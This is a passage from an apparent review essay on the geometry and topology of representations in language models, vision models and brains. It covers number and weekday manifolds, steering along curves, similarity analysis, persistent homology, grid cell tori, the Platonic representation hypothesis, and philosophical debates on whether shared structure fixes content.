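To identify the shape, they compared six candidates with a smooth curve that had no repeating part. A "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number, fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases, a torus (the product of two circles) in another 230, and a circle in only four. The helix is a special case of the ribbon, so this result refines earlier reports of helices. The comparison penalises unneeded flexibility, but it can't identify a shape that is not among the candidates.

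Most of the shapes seemed to come from other quantities. When Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities, the evidence for the shape became stronger in only 19% of 1,330 cases. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by detecting the product 21. The last digit had no shape of its own in any of the 30 cases tested. The researchers had expected this from the arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the model fails to represent the digit.

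To test whether the answers depended on the shapes, they replaced part of each activation with its average. Doing this for all the directions found by the probe reduced accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average, and doing it for only the directions the shape occupies, at most five, reduced accuracy by 7.7 points. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. The intervention removes entire directions without moving an activation along the shape, so it shows that the models use those directions but not that they use the ribbon's shape.

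### Moving along a curve

If a model represents a variable on a curve, adding a fixed vector may push the activation off the curve. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.2 in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations formed a curve.

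The researchers then tried to shift the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. They first moved the activations along the straight line from the average for 300 to the average for 700. When the predictions reached a mean of 500, their spread was much too wide. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to 100.

The curve had an advantage in this test because it passes close to activations the model produces when the mean really is 500. The result still shows that the halfway point of a straight line need not represent the halfway value. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe for each mean and steered with a smoothly changing mixture of the probes' weights. This preserved the spread too, but only for means between 300 and 500. Modell reports a similar intervention on Llama 2-7b, where steering along the curve for time influenced the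 release years the model gave for songs, films and books.

For weekdays, it is less clear what lies between the known values. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth closed curve through a model's seven weekday representations. As they moved along the curve, the model's output changed smoothly from one day to the next, according to Gupta and colleagues' account of the experiment. Engels and colleagues had also found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's representation towards the previous day. Both results suggest that the weekday representations lie on a continuous ring.

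Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened near Llama's output, at layer 28 of 32. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, staying almost constant near each weekday and changing quickly in between. They argue that Wurgaft and colleagues got a smooth result because they intervened late, where activations translate almost directly into scores for words.

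They also checked whether the gaps between weekdays represent anything. Times of day shifted the weekdays by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A shift of the same size off the ring, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed it by one to two hours.

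In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the ring. The activation stayed close to one day's direction, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, representations of the same weekday were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from context, which shifted all seven days alike. After the researchers subtracted these shifts, seven separate clusters remained.

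These findings agree with the theorem of Modell and colleagues if "weekday" is a variable with seven values, since its representation should then consist of seven points. Seven separate points have the same topology whether they lie on a circle, on a line or in no order, so the circular arrangement of the weekdays is a fact about the distances between them. Calling it a topological circle would require evidence that the model also uses the points on the circle between the weekdays.

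The step pattern is weaker evidence for separate states than the empty gaps. Gupta and colleagues found that the pattern shrank but did not disappear when they excluded the model's scores for weekday names, so much of it arises because there are only seven such names. They also caution that weekdays are already discrete, and leave continuous variables such as colour to future work. The character count may behave differently. Probes for it have a typical error of about five characters, which suggests that neighbouring counts overlap, with no gaps like those between weekdays.

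### Circles from word statistics

Circles and curves may come from patterns in the training text. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues that attributes such shapes to symmetry in the statistics of language. Suppose, for example, that the association between two seasons in a text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. A season scores 3 with itself, 2 with each neighbouring season and 1 with the opposite one. The table of scores is symmetric in that replacing every season with the next one leaves it unchanged.

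Subtracting the average score of 2 gives 1, 0 and −1. These are the inner products between the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), which represent spring, summer, autumn and winter respectively. A model whose inner products reproduce the scores, apart from the constant, must therefore place the seasons evenly around a circle.

On this account, a model can acquire a circle without having to calculate with seasons. This would explain how Llama could arrange cyclic concepts in a circle but do the arithmetic in base 10. It may also explain why the curve of years in GPT-2 is uneven. Texts probably mention recent years more often than early ones, so moving every year forward by a decade would change the statistics. The years therefore lack the symmetry that would space them evenly.

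## Comparing minds and models by distances or by neighbourhoods

Researchers can use people's similarity judgements and brain activity as an independent check on the distances in a network. They can't compare coordinates directly, because a brain scan may record a few hundred points in a region while a network layer has thousands of units, and no unit has an obvious counterpart in the scan. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing distances between responses. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) reviews how neuroscientists use this method to relate brains, behaviour and computational models.

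### From responses to a correlation

Researchers show both systems the same stimuli. Within each system, they measure the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli and enter these distances in a table. Then they calculate how strongly the two tables correlate. With four pictures, each system has six distances, however many units it has:

| Pair | Brain region | Network |
|---|---|---|
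| cat, dog | 2 | 3 |
| car, truck | 3 | 2 |
| cat, car | 9 | 12 |
| dog, car | 10 | 11 |
| cat, truck | 11 | 10 |
| dog, truck | 12 | 9 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the columns is 0.88, because both systems place the animals far from the vehicles. Otherwise their distances differ. The dog and the truck are the farthest apart of any pair in the brain region, but they are the closest animal and vehicle in the network. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.37. The two systems can therefore look very similar or only slightly similar, depending on which correlation is used.

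Rotating a system's responses doesn't change its table, but stretching one coordinate does.

### Compressing small and large distances

In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) suspect that much of the detail in such tables is uninformative. Differences between small distances may be measurement noise, and differences between large distances may not matter, since two pictures that a brain region already distinguishes perfectly don't become more distinguishable when the region's responses to them move further apart.

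Lin and Kriegeskorte therefore choose a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Distances of l or less become 0, distances of u or more become 1, and a distance d between them becomes (d − l)/(u − l). With l = 0.2 and u = 0.8, distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

If the limits are close together, the new table records little more than which stimuli are neighbours, and Lin and Kriegeskorte call it topology-sensitive. Limits that are far apart preserve most of the geometry. In the example with four pictures, limits of 4 and 8 turn both columns into 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, so the correlation rises to 1. Discarding the differences improves the comparison if they are noise, but it is a mistake if they reflect how the two systems work.

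Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate the advantage with 40 points along a figure of eight. The figure has two loops if the line crosses itself, but only one if a small gap separates the strands at the crossing. The gap barely changes the distances between points, so the ordinary tables for the two versions are almost the same. A table with l = 0 and u = 0.075 reveals the crossing. So does a table of shortest paths through neighbouring points, because many paths are shorter when they can pass through the crossing.

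They then tested whether the method helps to recognise the same brain region in different people. They used scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, and made tables for eight regions. For each person, they averaged everyone else's tables region by region, then matched each of that person's tables to the closest average.

A mixture of topology and geometry, with l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, identified the regions most accurately. These limits refer to ranks, so the closest 40% of the 1,891 pairs counted as identical, the most distant 35% counted as equally far apart, and the remaining quarter kept graded distances. But several other settings were about as accurate, and the topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive settings did not differ significantly (p = 0.434). Accuracy was significantly worse when both limits were low, so that only very close neighbours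 counted.

In a similar test on networks, Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier from different random starting weights and tried to identify which layer a table came from. When they added a little noise to the distances, topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive tables again worked equally well. Once the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.2, the geometry-sensitive tables worked better. One likely reason is that a little noise can push a distance from 0 to 1 when the limits are almost equal.

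The topological version was therefore robust to the loss of most of the distance information, but it did not identify regions or layers better than the standard method. Lin and Kriegeskorte don't recommend it as a general replacement, and they give an example of what it can miss. Line orientations form a circle, since a line turned by 180 degrees looks the same. A brain may represent vertical and horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones, which stretches parts of the circle but leaves its topology unchanged.

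### Persistent homology on a ring of points

Brown and Farivar (2025), in *The topology of representational geometry*, object that a table of compressed distances still does not describe a shape. They prefer persistent homology, which links points that lie within a growing distance threshold and records the range of thresholds over which each hole lasts.

Suppose six points lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and two points are linked when the distance between them is no more than a chosen threshold. Neighbouring points are 1 apart, points two steps apart are about 1.73 apart, and opposite points are 2 apart. Below a threshold of 1, the points are separate. At 1, they link up into a single loop. At 1.73, the links between points two steps apart complete triangles, and filling these in removes the loop. The filled triangles form the surface of an octahedron, which encloses a cavity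 until the threshold reaches 2. The cavity is an artefact, since the points lie in a flat ring, and it lasts over a narrower range of thresholds than the loop. Such artefacts are one reason analysts look for features that last over a wide range.

Adding a seventh point at the centre removes the loop. This point is at distance 1 from every other point, so the triangles that fill the ring appear at the same threshold as the ring. Leaving the greys out of a set of colours can create a loop in the same way.

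Persistent homology can detect differences that a correlation between distance tables misses. Brown and Farivar sampled 1,000 points from a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and projected them onto a flat ring. A torus has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, while a flat ring has only one. The distance tables for the two shapes nevertheless had a rank correlation of 0.986.

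Brown and Farivar also reanalysed a well-known comparison of four people and two monkeys who had seen the same 92 pictures. Earlier researchers had concluded from the distance tables that humans and monkeys represent objects similarly in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Persistent homology, however, showed significant differences between the species in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001). In the human data, animate and inanimate objects formed two clusters, joined by two thin chains that closed a loop. The monkey data had a central cluster of faces with branches for bodies and hands.

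This is weak evidence for a difference between the species, because the human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from electrodes. The test also compares the thresholds at which features appear and disappear, so it can treat a small ring and a large one as different even though they have the same topology. Noise is another problem, since Brown and Farivar's second dataset, from people watching films, had an average of about 276 loops per table, but only about 0.1 loops per table passed a significance test.

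### The torus in grid cells

The evidence for a particular shape is much stronger for grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of where they are. As a rat explores a box, each grid cell fires at places that form a regular hexagonal pattern. The cells are grouped into modules, and within a module the patterns have about the same spacing but are shifted from cell to cell.

If the patterns were perfectly regular, moving by one full spacing along either of two directions would return the whole module to the same activity. Its state would therefore have two cyclic coordinates. Similarly, in some old video games, a character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Joining the opposite edges of such a screen makes a torus.

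Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this torus in six modules from three rats. They reduced each module's activity to six dimensions and applied a variant of persistent homology. In all six modules, the activity had a single connected piece, two long-lasting loops and one long-lasting cavity, as expected for a torus. These features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

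The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track, where the individual cells' patterns were less regular. Gardner and colleagues found it in five modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. A sleeping rat's surroundings can't produce the pattern, so this supports theories in which connections between the cells do. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still.

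*Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (2025) points out that counting holes doesn't prove a shape is a torus, because a hollow ball with two rings attached also has one piece, two loops and one cavity. A stricter test, which also checks how the loops and the cavity are related, confirmed a torus in 17 of 27 cases from Gardner and colleagues' data. The other ten may lack a torus or have too little data to reveal one.

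di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, treat the torus as a matter of degree and score each module's resemblance to an ideal torus from 0 to 1. In one module, including cells that also respond to the direction of the head lowered the score for loops from 0.75 to about 0.25. Randomly shifting the cells' firing times by between 100 and 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but hardly changed the hexagonal patterns. A rat takes several seconds to get from one of a cell's firing places to the next, so such small shifts leave the map of places almost intact. From this and from simulations, di Sarra and colleagues conclude that rhythms in brain activity help to produce the torus, and that hexagonal patterns alone are not enough.

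The torus shows that a module's activity has two cyclic variables, but not what they represent. Gardner and colleagues linked them to location by comparing the activity with the rats' movements. A module has almost the same activity at places one spacing apart, so no region of its torus stands for a single place, such as one corner of the box. In Gärdenfors's terms, the torus resembles a domain that nobody has yet divided into concepts. To find concepts in it, we would need evidence of regions or typical cases.

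The topology also doesn't determine the distances. According to *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry*, the torus expands when the animal runs faster, but the number of holes stays the same. *How high is ‘high’?* (2025) treats it as a further question whether distances on the torus match distances in the room.

### Which object is the odd one out?

Researchers can compare models with a large set of human judgements about everyday objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the THINGS database, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. Each time, they saw three pictures and chose the one least similar to the other two. The judgements cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. Researchers fit a space to them, as in multidimensional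 scaling, and use it to predict the rest.

To get a vision model to pick the odd one out of three pictures, researchers usually compute the dot product of the activations for each pair and treat the pair with the highest result as the most similar. If the activations are (1,1) for a cat, (2,1) for a dog and (2,0) for a car, the results are 3 for the cat and dog, 2 for the cat and car, and 4 for the dog and car, so the cat is the odd one out. Doubling the second coordinate changes the results to 6, 2 and 4, which makes the car the odd one out. Since this rescaling need not affect a network's output, two networks that classify every picture identically can differ in how well they match people's choices.

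*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* takes advantage of this by learning the linear map and shift that best fit human choices. In effect, the map selects a new inner product. Without such a map, a model may score low even if it has the information behind human judgements. Because the map was trained on human answers, a high score with it is weaker evidence that the model had already organised the objects as people do.

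Scores also need to be compared with a floor and a ceiling. Random guessing scores 33% on average, but *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that always choosing the same position would have scored 39% on its object test, because the correct answers were unevenly distributed. Several small models came close to doing this. The ceiling is 86.3%, which is how often the choice most people made in one round matched the choice most people made in a repeat. A model that scores 60% therefore reaches 70% of the ceiling, but is only 44% of the way from the 39% floor to the ceiling.

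The ceiling can be much lower. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A three-dimensional space fitted to their answers predicted 75% of new ones. Two people also agreed 75% of the time, so a more accurate space could hardly have scored higher on such data.

Part of the remaining gap may come from context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) tested models on a version of the task in which extra pictures could change which of three seemed the odd one out. The vision model DINOv2, already adjusted to match human judgements, chose the same picture as people 57.7% of the time. Further training without the context raised this to 59.8%, while a version that used the context reached 68.7%. Two other models improved by similar amounts. Like Tversky's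 experiments with countries, this counts against using one fixed metric for all judgements.

Language models can also answer the odd-one-out questions directly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional space to each set of answers from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' spaces strongly resembled the human one, with dimensions for properties such as being an animal or having a fine pattern. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) extended the approach to 77 models, with 35,000 judgements from each. However, these answers are evidence about a model's behaviour, and the similarities they imply may not match the distances between its activations.

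In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) compared Llama's activations with a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated 360 words on scales such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. For each of 32 scales, they found a direction in Llama's activation space by subtracting the activations for words at one end of the scale from those for words at the other. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, at more than 0.8 for the best scales and just over 0.3 for the worst.

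The angles between the directions matched human associations too. If people tended to rate beautiful things as soft, the directions for "beautiful" and "soft" had a high cosine similarity. Steering a word towards "beautiful" then also made the model more likely to call it soft. This suggests that the angles affect the model's behaviour. The causal inner product tends to make most directions perpendicular, so it could hide these relations.

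### Do models converge on one representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if the networks have different designs or process different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, because the networks would be converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data.

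The best evidence about what vision models share comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They collected 162 models' responses to 22,248 pictures of the THINGS objects. They turned each model's distances into similarities and broke these down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a strength of zero or more. Then they measured how consistently each of the resulting 8,100 dimensions recurred in the other models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with a typical score of 0.84 between repeated analyses of the same model.

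The most widely shared dimensions were also the easiest for people to understand. Human raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions grouped objects by meaning, for example as animals or food. Models with more of these dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements and activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

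These findings support the claim that models converge on some human-like distinctions, but not that greater capability causes this convergence, since neither size nor performance explained how many shared dimensions a model had. The dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its similarities as the shared ones, so a single correlation between two models' tables reflects both kinds.

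Critics question the measurements behind the original hypothesis. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in another. It equals 1 if the two sets of similarities match apart from an overall scale. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. A high score may therefore come from the models' shared design rather than from what they learned. But this result also depends on the measure. In Mahner and colleagues' analysis, untrained vision networks scored close to the minimum.

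Gröger and colleagues (2026) offer an "Aristotelian" alternative in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, they found that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Part of the reason is that researchers compare many pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best score is likely to be higher even if nothing matches. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues measured how similar the models looked after shuffling the inputs.

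After the correction, the overlap between nearest neighbours still rose with model size, but CKA and other measures of overall geometry no longer clearly did. Larger models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but not clearly in how close they placed them. The cat, dog, car and truck show how this can happen. Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, although the rank correlation of the distances is only 0.37.

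Agreement of this kind would be enough for a theory like Mormann's, which depends only on which typical cases are closest. But the nearest neighbours in these studies are other inputs, not typical cases, and researchers still use distances to find them. The correction is also in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can remove a real trend in overall geometry, so they consider global convergence an open question.

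Yao and colleagues add that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until its defenders specify which differences between representations count. If every invertible linear map is allowed, any three linearly independent activations in a three-dimensional space can be turned into any other such three. A measure that ignores these maps would give the two sets a perfect match, whatever the inputs were. The same happens in larger spaces whenever the activations are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as inputs. If only rotations, reflections and shifts are allowed, the distances between activations would have to match exactly across models, which generally can't happen when the models are very different. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even a well-defined match in structure may not be enough to show that models represent the same things.

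The choice of inputs matters as much as the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) emphasises that the activations researchers compare depend on both the model and its inputs. A test with animals and vehicles can produce high agreement between any two systems that separate these groups, while a test with only dog breeds removes that contrast and could hide the agreement. Mahner and colleagues checked their result by replacing the THINGS pictures, which mostly show single objects, with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes. The ranking of models by how much they shared with the others stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81.

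## Whether the same structure gives the same content

Two systems can place the same pictures at matching distances from one another without representing the same things. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what that state is about. In a network, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space and the content might be zebras. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both. Distances are facts about vehicles, and philosophers have debated since around 1990 whether those distances also determine content.

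### Churchland's proposal

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that the meaning of a network's state is its position in activation space, so nearby states have similar meanings. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings that this view would explain. People largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

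In 1992, Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that "close together" only makes sense within one space. To say that your concept of a dog resembles mine, we have to place both concepts in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore describe a space of faces in which one dimension stands for the width of the nose. If that dimension stood for the person's weight instead, faces that are close together would no longer look alike. Churchland therefore explains why two concepts have the same meaning by assuming that the dimensions of their spaces have the same meanings.

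### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell replied that points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own networks, so we don't need to know what the dimensions mean. They measured this by correlating the two sets of distances, an early version of the similarity correlations that researchers now use to compare brains and models.

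In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data consisted of 627 samples, each described by the light measured at 12 wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they presented the samples in four ways. Three encoded the measurements, as decimals, binary digits or bell curves. The fourth gave the network only the sample's serial number, which carried some information because the samples were ordered by colour. They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units.

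Distances in the hidden layers correlated at more than 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and at more than 0.8 between networks with different encodings of the measurements. Correlations with the serial-number networks were somewhat lower. A second experiment varied the hidden layer from one to ten units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes with the same kind of input correlated at 0.93 on average, but networks trained on measurements correlated with those trained on serial numbers at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason.

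The experiments show that networks with different numbers of units can be compared and can turn out very similar. They are weaker evidence about networks with different senses. The decimal and bell-curve inputs had almost the same distances before training, so those two "species" hardly differed. Only the serial numbers were a substantially different sense, and the agreement was weakest there.

The method also depends on labels. Laakso and Cottrell knew which colour sample had caused each activation, and they used these labels to match distances in one network with distances in the other. The correlation therefore measures how well two structures agree once we know which points correspond, but it doesn't identify the corresponding points.

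### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question. A neural dimension is the activity of one neuron, while a semantic dimension is a respect in which things can be compared, such as hardness. Showing that brains with different numbers of neurons can be in similar states is like showing that a vacuum tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers, and it leaves open whether the brain states have similar meanings.

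Fodor and Lepore support this with an example about rocks. Suppose I compare things only by hardness, colour and weight. You use these dimensions too, but also compare things by how animate they are, and you think rocks are much more animate than turtles. We both put rocks at the same position on the three dimensions we share, but we hardly have the same concept of a rock. The example is effective against Churchland's suggestion that we can compare a small space with the matching part of a larger one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell, who use all the distances between points in each space. If rocks and turtles are 3 units apart on the shared dimensions and 4 units apart in animacy, their Euclidean distance is 3 for me and 5 for you, so the comparison detects the difference.

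A harder problem is how much difference to allow. In another of their examples, you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, but I have never heard of Guadalajara. Any two people differ in many beliefs like this one. A correlation of 0.9 means that two spaces are similar overall, but it doesn't establish whether two people mean the same thing by "Nebraska".

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar meanings could replace identical ones. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Someone who treats concepts as regions can reply that two people with slightly different regions for "dead" agree about nearly every case. Anyone who gives this reply can explain how the two people communicate, but has to concede that they don't mean exactly the same thing.

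### Which point is Monday?

Even if two spaces match perfectly, we may not be able to work out from the distances what any point represents. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal intervals on a circle, a tidier version of the rings found in language models. Rotating the circle by one place moves Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, without changing any distance. There are seven such rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and seven reflections, each of which keeps one day in place and reverses the order of the others. The week can therefore be mapped onto itself in 14 ways without changing any distance, so someone who knew only the distances could not tell which point was Monday.

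Knowing which direction leads to the next day would rule out the seven reflections, because they turn "next" into "previous". It would not rule out the rotations, since every day has a next day.

Topology leaves even more possibilities open. Seven separate points have the same topology in any order, so all 5,040 ways of rearranging them preserve it. If the representation is a continuous circle, infinitely many maps preserve its topology, including ones that stretch some parts and compress others.

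Mormann's polar spaces have the same problem. In the earlier example with five shades from typical red to typical yellow, we can swap the two typical shades and swap x1 with x3. Each shade's closest poles are swapped to match, so nothing in the space distinguishes "red" from "yellow". If we know only that a space has five colour concepts, one for each pole, we can rearrange them in 120 ways. Adding Mormann's relation of contact reduces this to ten ways if the colours form a circle and two if they form a line.

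The distances become much more useful once we know what a few points represent. If we know which point is Monday, only two of the 14 maps remain, and if we also know which is Tuesday, only one remains. With topology alone, we would need to identify six of the seven days before we could infer the last. We can therefore use structure to infer what the other points represent once we have labeled a few, but we can't get the first labels from structure in a space as regular as this one.

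### Inverted colours

A well-known puzzle about colour experience has the same form. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes a version that goes back to John Locke. Two people have systematically inverted experiences, so tomatoes look to one as grass looks to the other, and vice versa. Both have learned to call tomatoes "red" and grass "green". If the inversion also preserves all the similarities between colours, the two people will agree about which colours are most alike.

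The puzzle is about experience, while a theory of concepts is about what thoughts represent. But an inversion can go unnoticed only if the colour space has a symmetry, like the rotations of the week. Human colour space doesn't seem to have a symmetry that swaps yellow and blue, for example, because the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues. Someone whose experiences of yellow and blue were swapped, with everything else unchanged, would judge some similarities differently.

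### Newman's objection

The symmetry problem arises after we have decided that distances are the structure that matters. In 1928, the British mathematician Max Newman raised a problem that comes before that decision. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts or the relations are like. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because any collection with the right number of members has that structure if we may choose any relation we like.

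Seven coffee cups, for instance, can have the structure of the week if we number them from 1 to 7 and say that each cup is "followed" by the cup with the next number, and the seventh by the first. If any relation counts, any seven states of a network also have the structure of the week, so finding that structure shows only that there are seven states. Yao and colleagues similarly warn that a match between models means little if we may ignore too many differences between them.

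Newman's main point is that we need a reason to prefer some relations to others, and the structure alone can't provide one. Anyone who replies that distances between activations are real relations, while the order of the cups is invented, accepts this point, because that distinction doesn't come from the structure.

### Matching spaces without labels

Defenders of structure can answer the symmetry problem by pointing out that most real spaces are irregular. Suppose one person's distance between red and orange is 2, between orange and blue 4, and between red and blue 5. Another person has three unlabelled points p, q and r, with distances of 4 between p and q, 2 between q and r, and 5 between p and r. Of the six ways to match the points with the colours, only one preserves all three distances. Orange has to be q, because only q belongs to both of the shorter pairs. Red is then r and blue is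 p. If blue were 5 from both red and orange, we could swap red and orange without changing any distance, so the distances would not determine which point was red and which was orange.

Researchers call this unsupervised alignment. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used it to compare groups of people. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness to rate how different two colours looked, for pairs drawn from a set of 93. They averaged the ratings within groups of 128 people, then searched by computer for the matching between two groups' colours that best preserved the distances between them. They used the colour names only afterwards, to check the result.

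Between two groups with typical vision, the method matched 51% of the colours with themselves on average, compared with 1.1% by chance. For 94% of the colours, the correct match was among the five most likely. Between two colour-blind groups, the method matched 57% of the colours, but between typical and colour-blind groups it matched only 3.8%. In one such comparison, the distances had a correlation of 0.66, but only 1.1% of the colours matched. Two sets of distances can therefore have a fairly high correlation and still differ too much to identify the colours by structure alone.

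In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models. They gave the models pairs of the same 93 colours, written as web colour codes, and asked how similar the colours were. They compared the answers with the average ratings of all 426 people with typical vision. They also tested two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB, in case the models were just calculating distances from the codes.

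| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than LAB's, but GPT-4 matches more than twenty times as many colours. Its score is also higher than the 51% between two groups of people, probably because ratings averaged over 426 people contain less noise than ratings averaged over 128. But these are GPT-4's stated judgements, so they don't show that its activations have the same geometry.

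In the more recent *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) did use activations. They matched models trained only on images with models trained only on text, without using any information about which caption belonged to which image. They first sorted the images and the captions into 30 clusters each and looked for the pairing that best preserved the similarities among clusters. They repeated this with different samples and combined the results into a rough alignment. They then refined it by alternating between pairing individual images with captions and rotating one space to fit the other.

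Schnaus and colleagues then measured the percentage of captions that were closer to an image than its own caption. Random matching gives 50% and a perfect match gives 0%. The average over 21 pairs of models was 15.4%. When they aligned the spaces using images and captions from different collections, so that no image had its own caption in the data, the average was still 23.6%. By comparison, a model trained on 400 million captioned images scored 0.06%. Matching without known pairs typically gets the type of scene or object right, but not the details. Adding a few known pairs improves it a great deal.

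### What a match leaves open

These results show that some human and artificial spaces are irregular enough that we can use their structure to work out which points correspond, but not that corresponding points have the same content. In the 2025 study, Kawakita and colleagues describe a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They mention the match with language models as a reason for caution, since they don't claim that these models have colour experiences. Allen makes the same point about language models, although he attributes to the researchers the stronger hypothesis that the same structure implies the same experience.

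The colour-blind groups raise a further difficulty for a purely structural theory of content. The best structural match pairs almost none of their colours with the same colours in the typical groups. If this match determined content, most of the colour-blind groups' states would represent the wrong colours. More plausibly, a colour-blind person looking at a blue chip represents blue because of what caused the state and how the person uses it, even though blue has a different position in that person's space.

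A match between two models also doesn't show what either model represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that two separately trained models could share a distinction for which people have no concept. Researchers could locate the distinction in both models and test the effects of changing it, but still be unable to say what it means. The paper leaves open whether trained models contain such distinctions.

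Schnaus and colleagues found that alignment works only if the two spaces are similar enough, and that the usual ways of measuring this similarity require pairs already known to match. Someone with only the two structures would therefore find a best match but might not be able to tell whether it was any good.

### Inputs, outputs and use

Another reply to the symmetry problem is that content doesn't depend on structure alone. One point on the weekday circle represents Monday because the word "Monday" normally puts the network in that state, and because that state makes the network more likely to write "Monday". Rotating the circle would break these connections. This solves the problem and also explains why Laakso and Cottrell could label their points by the colour samples that caused them.

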